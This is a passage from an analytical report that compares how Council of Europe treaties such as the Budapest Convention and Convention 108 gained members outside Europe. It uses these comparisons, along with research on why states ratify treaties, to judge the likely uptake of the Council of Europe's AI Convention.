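Of the three, Russia had the easiest route into the treaty. It belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022, so for two decades it could have signed without an invitation. It refused, saying the treaty would violate its sovereignty. The best-known dispute is over a rule that lets police in one country obtain data stored in another without asking that country's government, if a person with lawful authority to disclose the data consents. Russia promoted a UN treaty instead. To join the Budapest Convention now, it would need the consent of every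 party, including Ukraine.

China is neither a party nor an observer. Its official cyberspace strategy supports UN work against cybercrime, and it has consistently backed Russia's proposals for a new UN treaty, according to EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded project on cyber diplomacy.

India's government has objected that it took no part in drafting the Budapest Convention. Rising cybercrime led it to reconsider in 2018, but worries about sharing data with foreign agencies remained. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* shows that India signed the UN convention on 25 September 2026.

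India could make the same objection to the AI Convention, which it also did not help to draft, and so could China. The objection has not stopped most governments, given that 34 countries acceded to the Budapest Convention without negotiating it. But a country of India's size can wait for a treaty it helps to write, while Fiji or Benin has less hope of shaping one. China and India together have more than a third of the world's population, so a treaty can gain many small countries and still leave out much of the world's population.

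A country can join both the Budapest Convention and the UN cybercrime treaty. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Joins UN Convention to Combat Cybercrime* reported that Kazakhstan signed the UN treaty in Hanoi in 2025. Kazakhstan joined the Budapest Convention a year later.

### Laws copied without joining

A country can use the Budapest Convention as a model for its own laws without becoming a party. Its parliament copies or adapts the treaty's offences and investigative powers, but the country takes on no duties towards the parties and gains none of their rights under the treaty.

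The Council of Europe's *The global state of cybercrime legislation 2013–2025* (2026) measured how far this has gone. By December 2025, according to that survey, 134 of the 193 UN member states had criminal offences corresponding to most of those in the treaty. In addition, 104 had most of the matching procedural powers, such as the power to order a company to preserve data before someone deletes it. The regional figures compare January 2013 with December 2025:

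| Region | UN members | States with matching offences | States with matching powers | Parties, signatories and invited states in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 6 → 34 | 5 → 27 | 18 |
| Americas | 35 | 10 → 24 | 5 → 19 | 18 |
| Asia | 42 | 13 → 21 | 8 → 12 | 8 |
| Europe | 48 | 38 → 46 | 31 → 37 | 46 |
| Oceania | 14 | 3 → 9 | 1 → 9 | 7 |
| World | 193 | 70 → 134 | 50 → 104 | 97 |

The treaty had 81 parties at the end of 2025, so at least 53 non-parties had matching offences and at least 23 had matching powers. The treaty had served as a guideline or source for 164 countries, though that count includes countries whose laws reflect its structure or concepts in only some provisions.

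It is harder to say how much of this change the treaty caused. In an activity report, the Council of Europe described the growth from 70 to 134 states as the "direct legislative impact" of its cybercrime office in Romania, which trains officials and helps governments draft laws. That office also compiled the figures, in a survey it calls "cursory", and warns that matching offences may not comply fully with the treaty.

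A more basic problem is that any government that modernised its criminal law after 2013 was likely to ban hacking and computer fraud, whether or not it had read the Budapest Convention. The survey would count such a law as a match, so it cannot show what these governments would have done without the treaty.

The procedural powers are better evidence, since a parliament is less likely to arrive at the treaty's particular set by chance. They spread fastest in Africa and Oceania, where membership also grew quickly, and slowly in Asia, where few countries joined. But the treaty may have encouraged new laws, or countries with new laws may have been the ones able to apply, because the Council of Europe expects a draft law first. The treaty probably supplied much of the wording that countries adopted, but the figures don't show that it was the reason they legislated.

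The AI Convention gives parliaments less wording to copy into national law than the Budapest Convention does. The Budapest Convention defines illegal access to a computer, and a parliament can put that definition into its criminal code with few changes. The AI Convention's duty to "adopt or maintain" measures on transparency leaves the parliament to work out what the measures should be. A government looking for a model AI law would find much more detail in the EU's AI Act.

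### Many signatures, few ratifications

The Budapest Convention has also grown through protocols. The Second Protocol, on electronic evidence, opened for signature on 12 May 2022. By mid-2026, 52 countries had signed it and four had ratified it, one short of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force.

The Council of Europe's status report of 2 June 2026 lists four ratifications (Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia), while its July leaflet on joining the treaty lists three and leaves out Costa Rica. The leaflet is out of date on this point, since Costa Rica ratified on 15 April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

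To carry out the protocol, a government must do much more than sign it. If a Japanese prosecutor investigating a fraud needs the name behind an email account held with a Serbian company, the request now normally goes from one government to the other. Under the protocol, the Japanese authorities could send an order for the subscriber's details directly to the company. Serbia must therefore have laws that let its companies answer foreign orders, and both countries must protect the personal data transferred.

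In December 2025, 30 to 40 governments were still writing those laws, according to the Council of Europe's legislation survey. This suggests that most signatories are slow rather than opposed. The work also continues after ratification. Hungary ratified in February 2026, and in September the Council of Europe and the European Commission were still training its prosecutors to use the protocol.

EU countries account for 22 of the 52 signatures. They needed the EU's permission to ratify because the protocol touches on matters covered by EU law. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2021) accompanied a plan to authorise them to do so "in the interest of the European Union". So far, only Hungary among them has ratified. The EU ratified the AI Convention itself, instead of its member states doing so. If it did the same with a future AI protocol, its single ratification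 would cover 27 countries but count only once towards entry into force.

Governments also gain little by ratifying the protocol before the United States does. A party can use it only with other parties, and many of the largest email and social media companies are American. The United States signed the protocol the day it opened for signature but has not ratified it.

The figures don't support blaming the slow progress on the treaty's wider membership. Thirty-five of the 45 European parties have signed and two have ratified. Of the 37 other parties in May 2026, 17 had signed and two had ratified. Parties in the newer regions are less likely to sign, but the long-standing European members have been just as slow to ratify.

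The First Protocol, which requires parties to criminalise racist and xenophobic acts committed through computers, shows a sharper regional divide. It opened for signature in January 2003, and 38 of the convention's 82 parties had joined it by June 2026. Of these, 33 are European, and the other five are Benin, Morocco, Paraguay, Rwanda and Senegal. The United States and Japan have not signed it. Countries around the world were willing to cooperate against hacking and fraud, but few outside Europe accepted a protocol that restricts speech.

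Protocols to the AI Convention are likely to raise similar disagreements about rights, for example over police use of facial recognition. These protocols would also matter more, because the AI Convention's main text contains only general duties, while the Budapest Convention works without either of its protocols.

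## Have other European treaties spread in the same way?

Most have not. The Budapest Convention had 39 parties from outside the Council of Europe by October 2026, far more than any of the six other open treaties compared here. Convention 108 on data protection has eight parties from other continents, and the Medicrime Convention on counterfeit medicines has six. The treaties on biomedicine (Oviedo), violence against women (Istanbul), match-fixing (Macolin) and national minorities have none.

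### Seven open treaties compared

The table uses the latest counts from 2026 and rounds the waiting times to the nearest month:

| Treaty | Opened for signature | Time to entry into force | Parties | Parties outside the Council of Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108 | January 1981 | 4 years 8 months | 55 | 9 (eight non-European states and Russia) |
| National Minorities | February 1995 | 3 years | 38 | 0 |
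| Oviedo | April 1997 | 2 years 8 months | 31 | 0 |
| Budapest | November 2001 | 2 years 7 months | 84 | 39 |
| Istanbul | May 2011 | 3 years 3 months | 39 | 1 (the EU) |
| Medicrime | October 2011 | 4 years 2 months | 23 | 8 (six African states, Belarus and Russia) |
| Macolin | September 2014 | 4 years 11 months | 17 | 0 |

Three of the seven treaties have attracted a country from another continent, or two of six excluding the Budapest Convention. Neither fraction is a reliable estimate of the AI Convention's chances, because the seven are a small selection of prominent treaties from a series in which the AI Convention is number 225. Swapping one or two would change the result a good deal. The seven also differ in subject, age and strictness, so it is hard to tell why some spread and others didn't. The table does show that opening a treaty to countries on other continents doesn't guarantee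 that any will join.

The newer treaties may still gain parties from outside the Council of Europe. The Budapest Convention had only five such parties at the end of 2013, twelve years after it opened. Macolin reached the twelve-year mark in September 2026 and has none, though Australia and Morocco have signed it.

### Treaties that stayed in Europe

One possible explanation is that governments will join a European treaty to catch criminals, but not to adopt European positions on moral and political questions. The Oviedo, Istanbul and National Minorities conventions fit this explanation.

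Non-member states that helped draft the Oviedo Convention could sign it from the start, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention for the protection of Human Rights and Dignity* (2015), but none has done so in 29 years. The treaty contains precise rules on medical ethics, and some caused difficulty even in Europe. Article 20 allows doctors to take regenerative tissue, such as bone marrow, from a person who cannot consent, but only for a brother or sister. Norwegian law also allowed donation to a parent or child. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the protection of human rights and dignity* lists reservations or declarations on this article from seven parties, including Norway. Germany and the United Kingdom never signed the treaty.

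The National Minorities convention is much less precise. It is a framework convention, like the AI Convention, and its drafters did not define "national minority", so each government decides whom the treaty protects. In declarations published in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Framework Convention for the protection of national minorities*, Sweden named five groups. Malta and Liechtenstein stated that they had no national minorities, and Liechtenstein called its ratification "an act of solidarity".

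Three countries joined the minorities treaty by accession: Azerbaijan, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Serbia. All three became members of the Council of Europe soon afterwards. Like the minorities treaty, the AI Convention leaves governments much room to decide what it requires of them. The minorities treaty's record suggests that such freedom makes joining easy without giving distant countries a reason to join. The comparison is imperfect, because in the 1990s the treatment of minorities was more urgent between European neighbours than between Europe and other continents.

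The Istanbul Convention came closer to gaining members outside Europe. In April 2020 the Committee of Ministers invited Kazakhstan and Tunisia to join, the first non-member states to express interest, according to the Council of Europe's *Kazakhstan and Tunisia invited to accede to the Istanbul Convention*. Neither had joined six years later. If the usual five-year limit applied, their invitations expired in April 2025.

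The Istanbul Convention has also lost support in Europe. Türkiye was the first country to ratify it, in 2012, and left in 2021. In *Promoting the Istanbul Convention and improving its implementation*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Gurmai (2026) counted 38 member states and the EU as parties and blamed organised disinformation for part of the opposition.

Macolin doesn't fit the explanation so well. It deals largely with crime, and its drafters wrote in the preamble that match-fixing "needs a global response" with support from non-member states (Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's official gazette, 2014). The AI Convention's preamble expresses a similar ambition. So far, two countries on other continents have signed Macolin, and none has ratified it.

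The Medicrime Convention fits this pattern better. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Convention on the counterfeiting of medical products* lists Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Morocco and Niger among the parties. Germany, Italy and Denmark signed more than a decade ago but have not ratified. Five of the six African parties are in West Africa, where counterfeit medicines are a serious problem, so their governments probably had more to gain from joining than some European ones.

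Saez (2015) reported in *Medicrime Convention Against Counterfeit Drugs To Enter Into Force In 2016* that Guinea's ratification brought Medicrime into force. Guinea had signed in 2012, more than three years before the treaty took effect. No African government can bring the AI Convention into force by ratifying it, because none helped to negotiate it.

### Convention 108 on data protection

Of the six, Convention 108 is the closest in subject to the AI Convention. It protects people when governments and companies process their personal data by computer. Parties must write basic rules into national law. For example, an organisation should collect data for a stated purpose and keep it accurate, and people should be able to see and correct the data it holds about them.

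All 46 members of the Council of Europe have ratified the treaty, as has Russia. The other eight parties joined between 2013 and 2019, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing*. Before a country joins, the committee that oversees the treaty gives an opinion on its request. The Council of Europe's *Parties* lists nine such opinions:

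| Country | Year of the opinion | Accession |
|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | 2011 | April 2013 |
| Mauritius | 2014 | June 2016 |
| Senegal | 2015 | August 2016 |
| Tunisia | 2015 | July 2017 |
| Cabo Verde | 2016 | June 2018 |
| Mexico | 2017 | June 2018 |
| Argentina | 2017 | February 2019 |
| Morocco | 2012 | May 2019 |
| Burkina Faso | 2016 | Not a party |

Uruguay joined 32 years after the treaty opened. Few countries outside Europe had general data protection laws in the 1980s, so few could have met its requirements then. Most countries that later applied got in, although Morocco took about seven years. Countries then seem to have stopped applying, and none from another continent has joined since May 2019.

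Some of them probably joined in the hope of easier trade with the EU. EU law restricts transfers of personal data outside the Union. If the European Commission finds that a country protects data adequately, companies can send data there without extra safeguards, which would help a call centre in Dakar or a software firm in Tunis win European customers. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main data protection law since 2018, the Commission should consider whether a country belongs to Convention 108 when it makes this decision.

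The evidence for that motive is limited. Uruguay and Argentina already had adequacy decisions, from 2012 and 2003 respectively, when they joined. None of the other six had obtained one by the end of 2025, while Japan, New Zealand and South Korea obtained theirs without joining Convention 108. Membership may help a country's case, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Four of the six without a decision had applied to join before the EU adopted the regulation in 2016, although older EU law already contained an adequacy test.

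Joining the AI Convention gives a country no prospect of better access to the European market, because the EU's AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision. A company in Senegal that sells AI systems in Europe must meet the same requirements whether or not Senegal joins the treaty.

### Why the 2018 update is still not in force

In October 2018 the Council of Europe opened for signature a protocol to modernise Convention 108. The revised treaty, known as Convention 108+, adds a duty to report serious data breaches and gives people new rights over automated decisions. Eight years later it had not taken effect.

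Part of the reason is the high threshold. The protocol amends the existing treaty, so at first it needed ratification by every party, including Russia. After five years, the requirement fell to 38 ratifications. Moldova supplied the 34th on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

A government must also do more work before it can ratify. Article 4 of *Convention 108 Plus*, the modernised text, requires each party to have the necessary national law in force by the time it ratifies, and to let the treaty's committee evaluate it. Monaco signed in 2018, but its parliament did not pass the new data protection law and approve the treaty until December 2024, according to news.mc. Monaco ratified three months later.

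National law can't be the whole explanation, though. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* shows that Belgium, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden have signed the protocol but not ratified it. All four already apply the EU's data protection regulation, which is at least as demanding in most respects. They may see little urgency because ratification would change little for their own citizens.

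Of the eight non-European parties, only Argentina, Mauritius and Uruguay have ratified the protocol. Cabo Verde and Tunisia have signed but not ratified it, and Mexico, Morocco and Senegal have done neither. The rate is higher in Europe, where 31 of 46 member states have ratified it.

The AI Convention's parties could avoid much of this trouble by putting new rules in separate protocols. An amendment to the main text needs every party's acceptance and, judging by Convention 108+, could take longer to come into force than a generation of AI systems stays in use.

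### A treaty that Africa wrote for itself

Some governments object that they had no part in drafting European treaties, but the African Union's Malabo Convention shows that governments can also be slow to ratify a treaty drafted in their own region. African governments adopted it in June 2014 to cover electronic commerce, personal data and cybersecurity, and only African Union members can join.

The African Union's cybersecurity treaty, the Malabo Convention, needed 15 ratifications to enter into force. Mauritania supplied the last on 9 May 2023, according to Data Protection Africa (2023), and the treaty took effect that June, almost nine years after its adoption. EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* notes that Egypt, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco, Algeria and Ethiopia had still not joined.

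By October 2025, 16 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified, according to Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025). Youth Democracy Cohort (2026), a campaign network, puts the number at 20 for 2026, which is still fewer than half of the members.

Chatham House blames the treaty's structure, which combines three subjects that African countries have generally regulated in separate laws. Those laws differ on matters such as the definition of cybercrime and standards for evidence. A government that agrees with the cybercrime chapter may therefore have to rewrite its data protection law before it can ratify.

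Several African countries moved faster on the Budapest Convention than on the African Union's Malabo Convention. Benin signed the Malabo Convention in January 2015 and Cameroon in August 2021, but neither had ratified it by July 2024, according to the African Union (2024). By then both had joined the Budapest Convention. Côte d'Ivoire joined both treaties. A treaty's European origin evidently did not deter these governments, at least when the treaty was useful to their police.

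### The AI Convention at two years old

The AI Convention turned two in September 2026. The table compares it with the treaties for which dated records allow a count on the second anniversary. Signatures include those of states that had also ratified:

| Treaty | Signatures | Ratifications | Signatures from outside Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Minorities | 34 | 8 | 0 |
| Oviedo | 24 | 4 | 0 |
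| Macolin | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| Medicrime | 23 | 2 | 3 |
| Convention 108 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| AI Convention | 21 | 1 | 5 |

The AI Convention and Convention 108 had the fewest ratifications by that age, with one each. The AI Convention's came from the EU, and no Council of Europe member had ratified it. Each of the other seven treaties, including the Budapest and Istanbul Conventions, had been ratified by at least one member by the same age.

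The signatures look better, especially because the EU's single signature covers 27 countries. Five signatories are from other continents, one more than the Budapest Convention had on its first day.

Medicrime, Convention 108 and Macolin also had only one or two ratifications after two years. They each took between four years two months and four years eleven months to enter into force. At the same pace, the AI Convention would take effect between November 2028 and August 2029. It could still take effect in 2027, but that would be faster than any of these three treaties.

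The Macolin Convention on match-fixing is the most useful precedent for how this might happen. Concerns among EU lawyers left it unclear until the last moment which national delegations could sign in 2014, according to *Convention against match-fixing signed by 15 States*, published by the European Olympic Committees' EU Office in Brussels. Few EU members ratified the treaty at first. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Convention on the Manipulation of Sports Competitions* shows that Norway, Portugal, Ukraine, Moldova and Switzerland brought it into force.

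All of these countries except Portugal have signed the AI Convention. If Norway, Ukraine, Moldova and Switzerland ratified it, their ratifications and the EU's would be enough to bring it into force. But more than two years passed between Macolin's third ratification, by Ukraine in January 2017, and its fourth, by Moldova in March 2019.

The two-year figures are a much weaker guide to eventual membership. The National Minorities convention had eight ratifications after two years and never gained a party outside Europe. Convention 108 had only one ratification at that point, and it now has eight parties on other continents. The AI Convention could therefore still spread despite its slow start, though its five signatories outside Europe are not a strong reason to expect many more.

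### Who already belongs to the older treaties

By late October 2026, 41 non-European states belonged to the Budapest Convention, Convention 108 or both. They already have some experience of the Council of Europe's treaties, so they are natural candidates for the AI Convention:

| Position on the AI Convention | Party to both older treaties | Budapest Convention only | Convention 108 only |
|---|---|---|---|
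| Negotiated and signed (5) | None | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States | Uruguay |
| Negotiated but has not signed (5) | Argentina | Australia, Costa Rica, Peru | Mexico |
| Did not negotiate and cannot yet join (31) | Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Morocco, Senegal, Tunisia | Benin, Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Colombia, Côte d'Ivoire, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Fiji, Ghana, Grenada, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, New Zealand, Nigeria, Panama, Papua New Guinea, Paraguay, Philippines, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Seychelles, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka, Tonga, Vanuatu | None |

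Six of the eight non-European parties to Convention 108 also belong to the Budapest Convention. Joining one treaty may make the next easier, because officials know the procedure and have contacts in Strasbourg. Or the same governments may have wanted to join both from the start. The overlap alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Every non-European signatory of the AI Convention already belonged to at least one of the older treaties, but so did all ten non-European states that negotiated it, and only negotiating states can sign at present. The overlap therefore reflects which countries took part in the talks more than which of them chose to sign.

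The 31 countries in the bottom row have had no chance to show whether they want to join, so the best evidence comes from the ten that could sign from the first day. Five of them have signed. Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru have not, although they know the Council of Europe's treaties and helped write this one.

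## What would a government gain or lose by joining the AI treaty?

A government would gain less from the AI Convention than from the Budapest Convention, which gives its members practical help that outsiders cannot demand. The AI Convention mostly governs how a state treats people at home, and a parliament can pass the same protections without joining. A member does get a say over the treaty's future and a way to show where it stands. That may be enough for countries that hope to join the EU, since they have to adopt stricter AI rules anyway, but it probably isn't enough for Brazil or India.

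### What members of the Budapest Convention receive

The main benefit is help with evidence held abroad. Suppose a fraud squad in Fiji traces stolen money to an account on a server in Ghana. Because both countries are parties to the treaty, Fiji can ask Ghana to make the hosting company keep the data for at least 60 days, so that it isn't deleted, and can then request the data itself. Ghana must have the legal powers to do this and a contact point available at all hours. The treaty covers electronic evidence of any crime, so Fiji could make the same requests in a murder case.

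Only members can claim this help. Any country may use the treaty as a model for its own laws, as the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding* points out, but copying the text doesn't oblige Ghana to help that country. A country outside the treaty needs some other agreement with Ghana, or has to rely on its goodwill.

The benefit also grows with each new member. At the end of 2004 the treaty had eight parties, so each had seven partners. By October 2026 it had 84, and the next country to join will have 84 partners from its first day. Some partners matter far more than others. The United States' ratification in 2006, for example, probably helped investigators more than the accession of several small states. But every accession gives countries outside the treaty a slightly better reason to join, which may be part of why it was still growing almost 25 years after it opened.

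The Council of Europe's leaflet for governments lists several other benefits. A party can join both protocols without a new invitation. It sits on the Cybercrime Convention Committee, where the parties assess how each party carries out the treaty, agree on how to interpret it and prepare new protocols. Internet companies may be more willing to answer requests from its police, because every party must have safeguards in its law. The Council of Europe cites only unspecified "indications" that companies are more willing. A party may also get priority for training and legal help, but so may a country that has only asked to join.

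The leaflet, which is promotional material, also overstates the case by claiming that joining has "no disadvantages". Members must answer requests as well as send them, so Fiji, for example, has to pay people to handle requests from Ghana. India has stayed out partly because it worries about sharing data with foreign agencies.

### Does the AI Convention offer the same?

The table sets the main benefits of the Budapest Convention beside the nearest provisions in the Council of Europe text of the AI Convention:

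| Benefit | Budapest Convention | AI Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Help from other parties | Specific duties to preserve data, provide evidence and extradite suspects | A general duty to cooperate and to exchange information "as appropriate" |
| Protocols | Two, open to every party | None yet |
| Committee seat | A working committee that issues guidance | A Conference of the Parties that has never met |
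| Companies abroad | Possibly more willing to answer police requests | No equivalent |
| Training and legal help | Parties and applicants may get priority | Parties should help outsiders to follow the treaty and join it |

The closest thing the treaty offers members to a service is an exchange of information. Under Article 25, parties share what they learn about AI that could seriously help or harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law, including risks found in research or in private companies. If a Norwegian regulator found that a recruitment system rejected disabled applicants, it could warn Japan, where employers might use the same system. Such warnings would become more useful as more countries joined. But Norway would decide whether a warning was appropriate, and the same article encourages parties to include non-members, so Japan might well get the warning without ratifying.

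The treaty's other duties do even less for fellow members. If Japan gives welfare claimants a way to contest an automated refusal, the claimants benefit, but Norway gains almost nothing. This is the biggest difference from the Budapest Convention, where one country's new law directly helps another country's police. So growth in the AI Convention's membership will not by itself make joining more attractive.

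The AI Convention does little for companies that sell AI in several countries. Common rules could in theory help them, but each party chooses how to carry out the treaty's duties, so two members could set quite different requirements for the same product.

A government that joins the AI Convention can take part in discussions about how to interpret it and what to add. Under the general rules in the Council of Europe's *Participation of Non-member States*, a state that accedes may also join later protocols. Each party can block an amendment or the invitation of a new party. The value of these powers depends on whether the treaty becomes important. A government that ratifies early is in effect betting that others will follow and that the protocols will contain more than the main text does.

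### Why governments join human rights treaties

Hathaway (2007), in *Why Do Countries Commit to Human Rights Treaties?*, described why it is puzzling that states join these treaties. A state that lowers its tariffs under a trade agreement gets lower tariffs in return, but a state that promises fair trials gets only a promise that other states will treat their own citizens fairly. States also cannot enforce a human rights treaty by retaliating, since no government would threaten to torture its own people because another country had tortured its citizens.

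The AI Convention poses the same puzzle, so research on human rights treaties is a reasonable though imperfect guide to who might join. The main studies cover UN treaties on subjects such as torture, and governments may think differently about AI.

Many governments probably join a treaty because they already agree with it and expect to change little. The AI Convention suits these governments well because it lets them "maintain" laws they already have. It is harder to see what would persuade other governments to join.

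**Fear of enforcement at home** can deter governments from joining a treaty. Hathaway studied whether more than 160 countries ratified three UN treaties, on torture, civil and political rights, and discrimination against women. Among countries with clean records, democracies were more likely to ratify than undemocratic states. But democracies with poor records were less likely to ratify, which Hathaway attributes to the risk that their courts and legislatures might force them to comply. In the most democratic countries, each step up a three-level scale of reported torture went with a roughly 30% lower chance of ratifying the torture convention. She found no clear effect in undemocratic countries.

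If AI follows this pattern, a democracy whose police and welfare offices rely heavily on automated decisions will be wary of joining the AI Convention, while a government that controls its courts will see little risk. But ratification may not create many new grounds for suing the democracy, because Article 14 requires remedies only to the extent that a state's international obligations already require them.

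**Reputation and aid** are the reasons researchers most often give for joining treaties, but there is surprisingly little evidence for them. Hathaway found that countries with political systems at most ten years old were roughly two to four times as likely as countries with older systems to ratify the three main treaties. She suggested that new regimes want to distance themselves from the old ones and attract aid, trade and investment.

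Nielsen and Simmons (2015), in *Rewards for Ratification*, tested whether countries are rewarded for ratifying treaties. They compared countries that had ratified UN agreements on torture and on civil and political rights with similar countries that had not, and looked for benefits over six years. Aid did not clearly rise after countries ratified any of the four agreements tested. Only 16 of 448 other versions of the analysis supported an aid reward. Officials in Norway and Germany, two countries likely to reward ratification, also told Nielsen and Simmons that their aid decisions did not depend on whether a country had ratified.

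The clearest positive result concerned trade agreements. Ratifying the covenant on civil and political rights was associated with a rise of 2.5 percentage points in the chance of signing a trade agreement with an existing member, and accepting individual complaints under the torture convention was associated with a similar rise. The other two agreements studied showed no such effect, and trade itself did not increase after ratification.

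Governments also received little praise for joining human rights agreements. In 34,335 EU press releases from 1985 to 2010, Nielsen and Simmons found 16 that praised a country for joining or carrying out such an agreement. Without looking for criticism, they also came across 31 that criticised a country for breaking one. They read every US State Department briefing that mentioned a country within the two weeks around its ratification, and none praised it for ratifying. Ratification did not reduce criticism from Amnesty International either.

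These results don't rule out rewards. For one of the agreements, the data were consistent with a gain of up to $2.74 per person over six years from a single donor, a sizeable increase on the average of $7.40. Leaders may also expect rewards that never come. An early member of a new AI treaty might also attract more attention than the hundredth party to an old one. Still, a government that ratified the AI Convention to obtain aid would be acting on very little evidence.

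A government may also join a treaty to **lock in reforms**, if it has just introduced new rights and fears that its successor will remove them. Nielsen and Simmons think such domestic reasons deserve more attention than foreign rewards, but they concede that broader support for the lock-in theory is "not especially strong". *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* (2009) argues that the theory poorly explains the many states that ratify a treaty and then violate it.

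Joining the AI Convention would do little to stop later governments from loosening a country's AI rules. A later government could withdraw with a little over three months' notice, or stay in and replace strict rules with looser ones that still satisfy the treaty's general duties. The treaty would be a stronger constraint in countries whose constitutions place treaties above ordinary laws, because a court there could strike down a law that broke it. Even then, the treaty's text would have to be definite enough for judges to apply.

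Governments may imitate neighbours that join the treaty. In Hathaway's data, a country's chance of ratifying was up to about 2% higher for each additional percentage point of countries in its region that had ratified. The result was no longer statistically significant when she controlled for the region itself, so neighbours may join the same treaties because they have similar histories and politics, not because they copy each other.

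Countries joined the Budapest Convention in regional waves, which fits either explanation. The AI Convention has not yet seen such a wave in Latin America, where only Uruguay has signed out of five eligible countries.

### The pull of the European Union

Seven of the AI Convention's 15 signatories from the Council of Europe are candidates for EU membership: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. That looks like a sign of EU influence, but other European states have signed at almost the same rate:

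| Council of Europe members outside the EU | Signed | Not signed |
|---|---|---|
| EU candidates (9) | 7 | Serbia, Türkiye |
| Others (10) | 8 | Azerbaijan, Monaco |

The comparison is rough, because some of the other ten also have close ties to the EU. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, for example, apply much of its market law. Georgia is a poor example of EU influence, since it signed less than three months after EU leaders warned that its accession process had in effect halted.

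The signing dates fit the idea of EU influence somewhat better. Four European states signed after June 2025, when the European Commission proposed that the EU ratify the treaty. Three were EU candidates, and the fourth, Armenia, had passed a law earlier that year declaring its wish to join. But four countries are too few to be conclusive.

Candidates for EU membership have a reason to sign the treaty even without pressure from Brussels. They must adopt EU law, including the AI Act, before they can enter the EU. Sentinella wrote in *Council of Europe's Framework Convention and its implications for global AI governance* that the treaty adds no burden for countries whose rules are close to the AI Act, because the Act goes further. A candidate can therefore join the treaty with little extra work and present this as evidence of good intentions. That evidence isn't very strong, since the EU can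 check directly whether the candidate has passed the necessary laws.

The EU has made membership and trade benefits depend on joining human rights treaties before. Hathaway pointed out that a country must join the European Convention on Human Rights before it can join the Union, and that certain trade preferences depend on ratifying several other treaties. The AI Convention is not one of them. If the EU added it to the requirements for trade preferences, some developing countries would have a reason to join, although some might ratify for the preferences and do little else. The EU might also hesitate to enforce the condition. Nielsen and Simmons cite research on the human rights clause in EU agreements, which found that the Union had never invoked the clause over a refusal to ratify.

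Access to the European market is a weaker reason to join the treaty than EU membership, because foreign companies in that market must follow the EU's AI Act whether or not their country has joined. When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply it to private companies through the AI Act, and it described those companies by their activities in the EU rather than their country of origin.

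If Uruguay ratified the AI Convention, a Montevideo firm selling recruitment software to Spanish employers would still face the same tests under the EU's AI Act. A separate agreement between the EU and Uruguay could help, because Article 39 of the Act allows approved bodies in partner countries to assess products for the European market. The firm might also save money if Uruguay modelled its own law on the Act. Neither step requires Uruguay to join the Convention.

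### What membership costs

For most countries, the largest cost is likely to be staff. Article 26 requires independent oversight, which a government can assign to an existing data protection authority or ombudsman, but that office will need staff who understand AI systems. Ministries will also need people to write and apply the rules on documentation and risk. A country with an AI law may already do most of this, but other countries would have to work out many of the details themselves because the treaty provides few.

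A government must submit its first report within two years of joining, covering what it has done about both public bodies and private companies. The parties have not yet chosen a format, so a report could be a few pages long or take several months to prepare.

Countries outside the Council of Europe that join the treaty also pay towards the Conference, because the organisation's expenses rise when outsiders join a treaty with a follow-up body, according to the Council of Europe's *Resolution CM/Res(2022)6* (2022). The sums may be modest, but a finance ministry will ask what the country gets in return, which at present is a seat in a body that hasn't met.

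Membership may also bring criticism. According to a Council of Europe brochure, the Conference will determine how far the parties are carrying out the treaty. The treaty's own wording is milder, referring to identifying problems and making recommendations. The parties could use the reports for rigorous reviews or ignore them. Either way, campaigners and opposition politicians could quote the treaty against their own government, which would hurt ministers but quite possibly benefit citizens.

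A country that joins late has limited influence over the treaty's text. It cannot opt out of individual articles, apart from the exception for federal states. It can propose an amendment, but under Article 28 the Committee of Ministers must approve the proposal before the parties vote on it. Non-European states have no seat on the Committee. A party such as Canada could block any amendment, but it could not pass its own without the Committee's approval.

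Non-members also accept a political risk by joining. If the Committee of Ministers cuts its relations with a non-member over serious human rights violations, Article 23 allows measures against that state in the Conference. European governments would decide whether to cut relations, and the state concerned would have no vote. The rule might reassure democracies that worry about whom they are admitting, but it could deter governments with poor human rights records.

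### Moldova, Uruguay, Brazil and India

Moldova has the strongest case for joining. It wants to enter the EU, so it must prepare for the AI Act anyway, and ratification would add little work. It belongs to the Council of Europe, so it has a vote in the Committee of Ministers and pays no separate contribution. As one of the treaty's first parties, it would also help write the rules of procedure and could veto later invitations, which is more influence than most small countries have over a treaty.

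Moldova might lose some of that influence if it joins the EU. The EU has decided that the Union alone should be a party to the treaty, and it has not explained what would happen to a new member state that had already ratified. Moldova might have to give up its separate place or follow a common EU position. Until it joins the EU, the main drawback of ratifying is that it takes up the time of officials who also have to introduce the rest of EU law.

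**Uruguay** would gain less and pay somewhat more. It would have to contribute to the Conference, and it cannot hope to join the EU. It could present itself to technology companies as a safe country that respects rights, though the research gives little reason to expect investment. It could also help write the rules if it ratified early enough, and it would have a veto over Brazil's invitation. Using that veto against its largest neighbour would be unwise, but holding it could give Uruguay some influence in regional talks about AI.

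Uruguay's record with older treaties doesn't point to a single motive. It applied to join Convention 108 before the EU recognised its data protection as adequate, and completed its accession afterwards. It has been invited to join the Budapest Convention, which would bring practical benefits, but has not yet done so. It has signed the AI Convention, which offers few such benefits, probably because signing is easy. Whether it goes on to ratify will better indicate how much it values the treaty.

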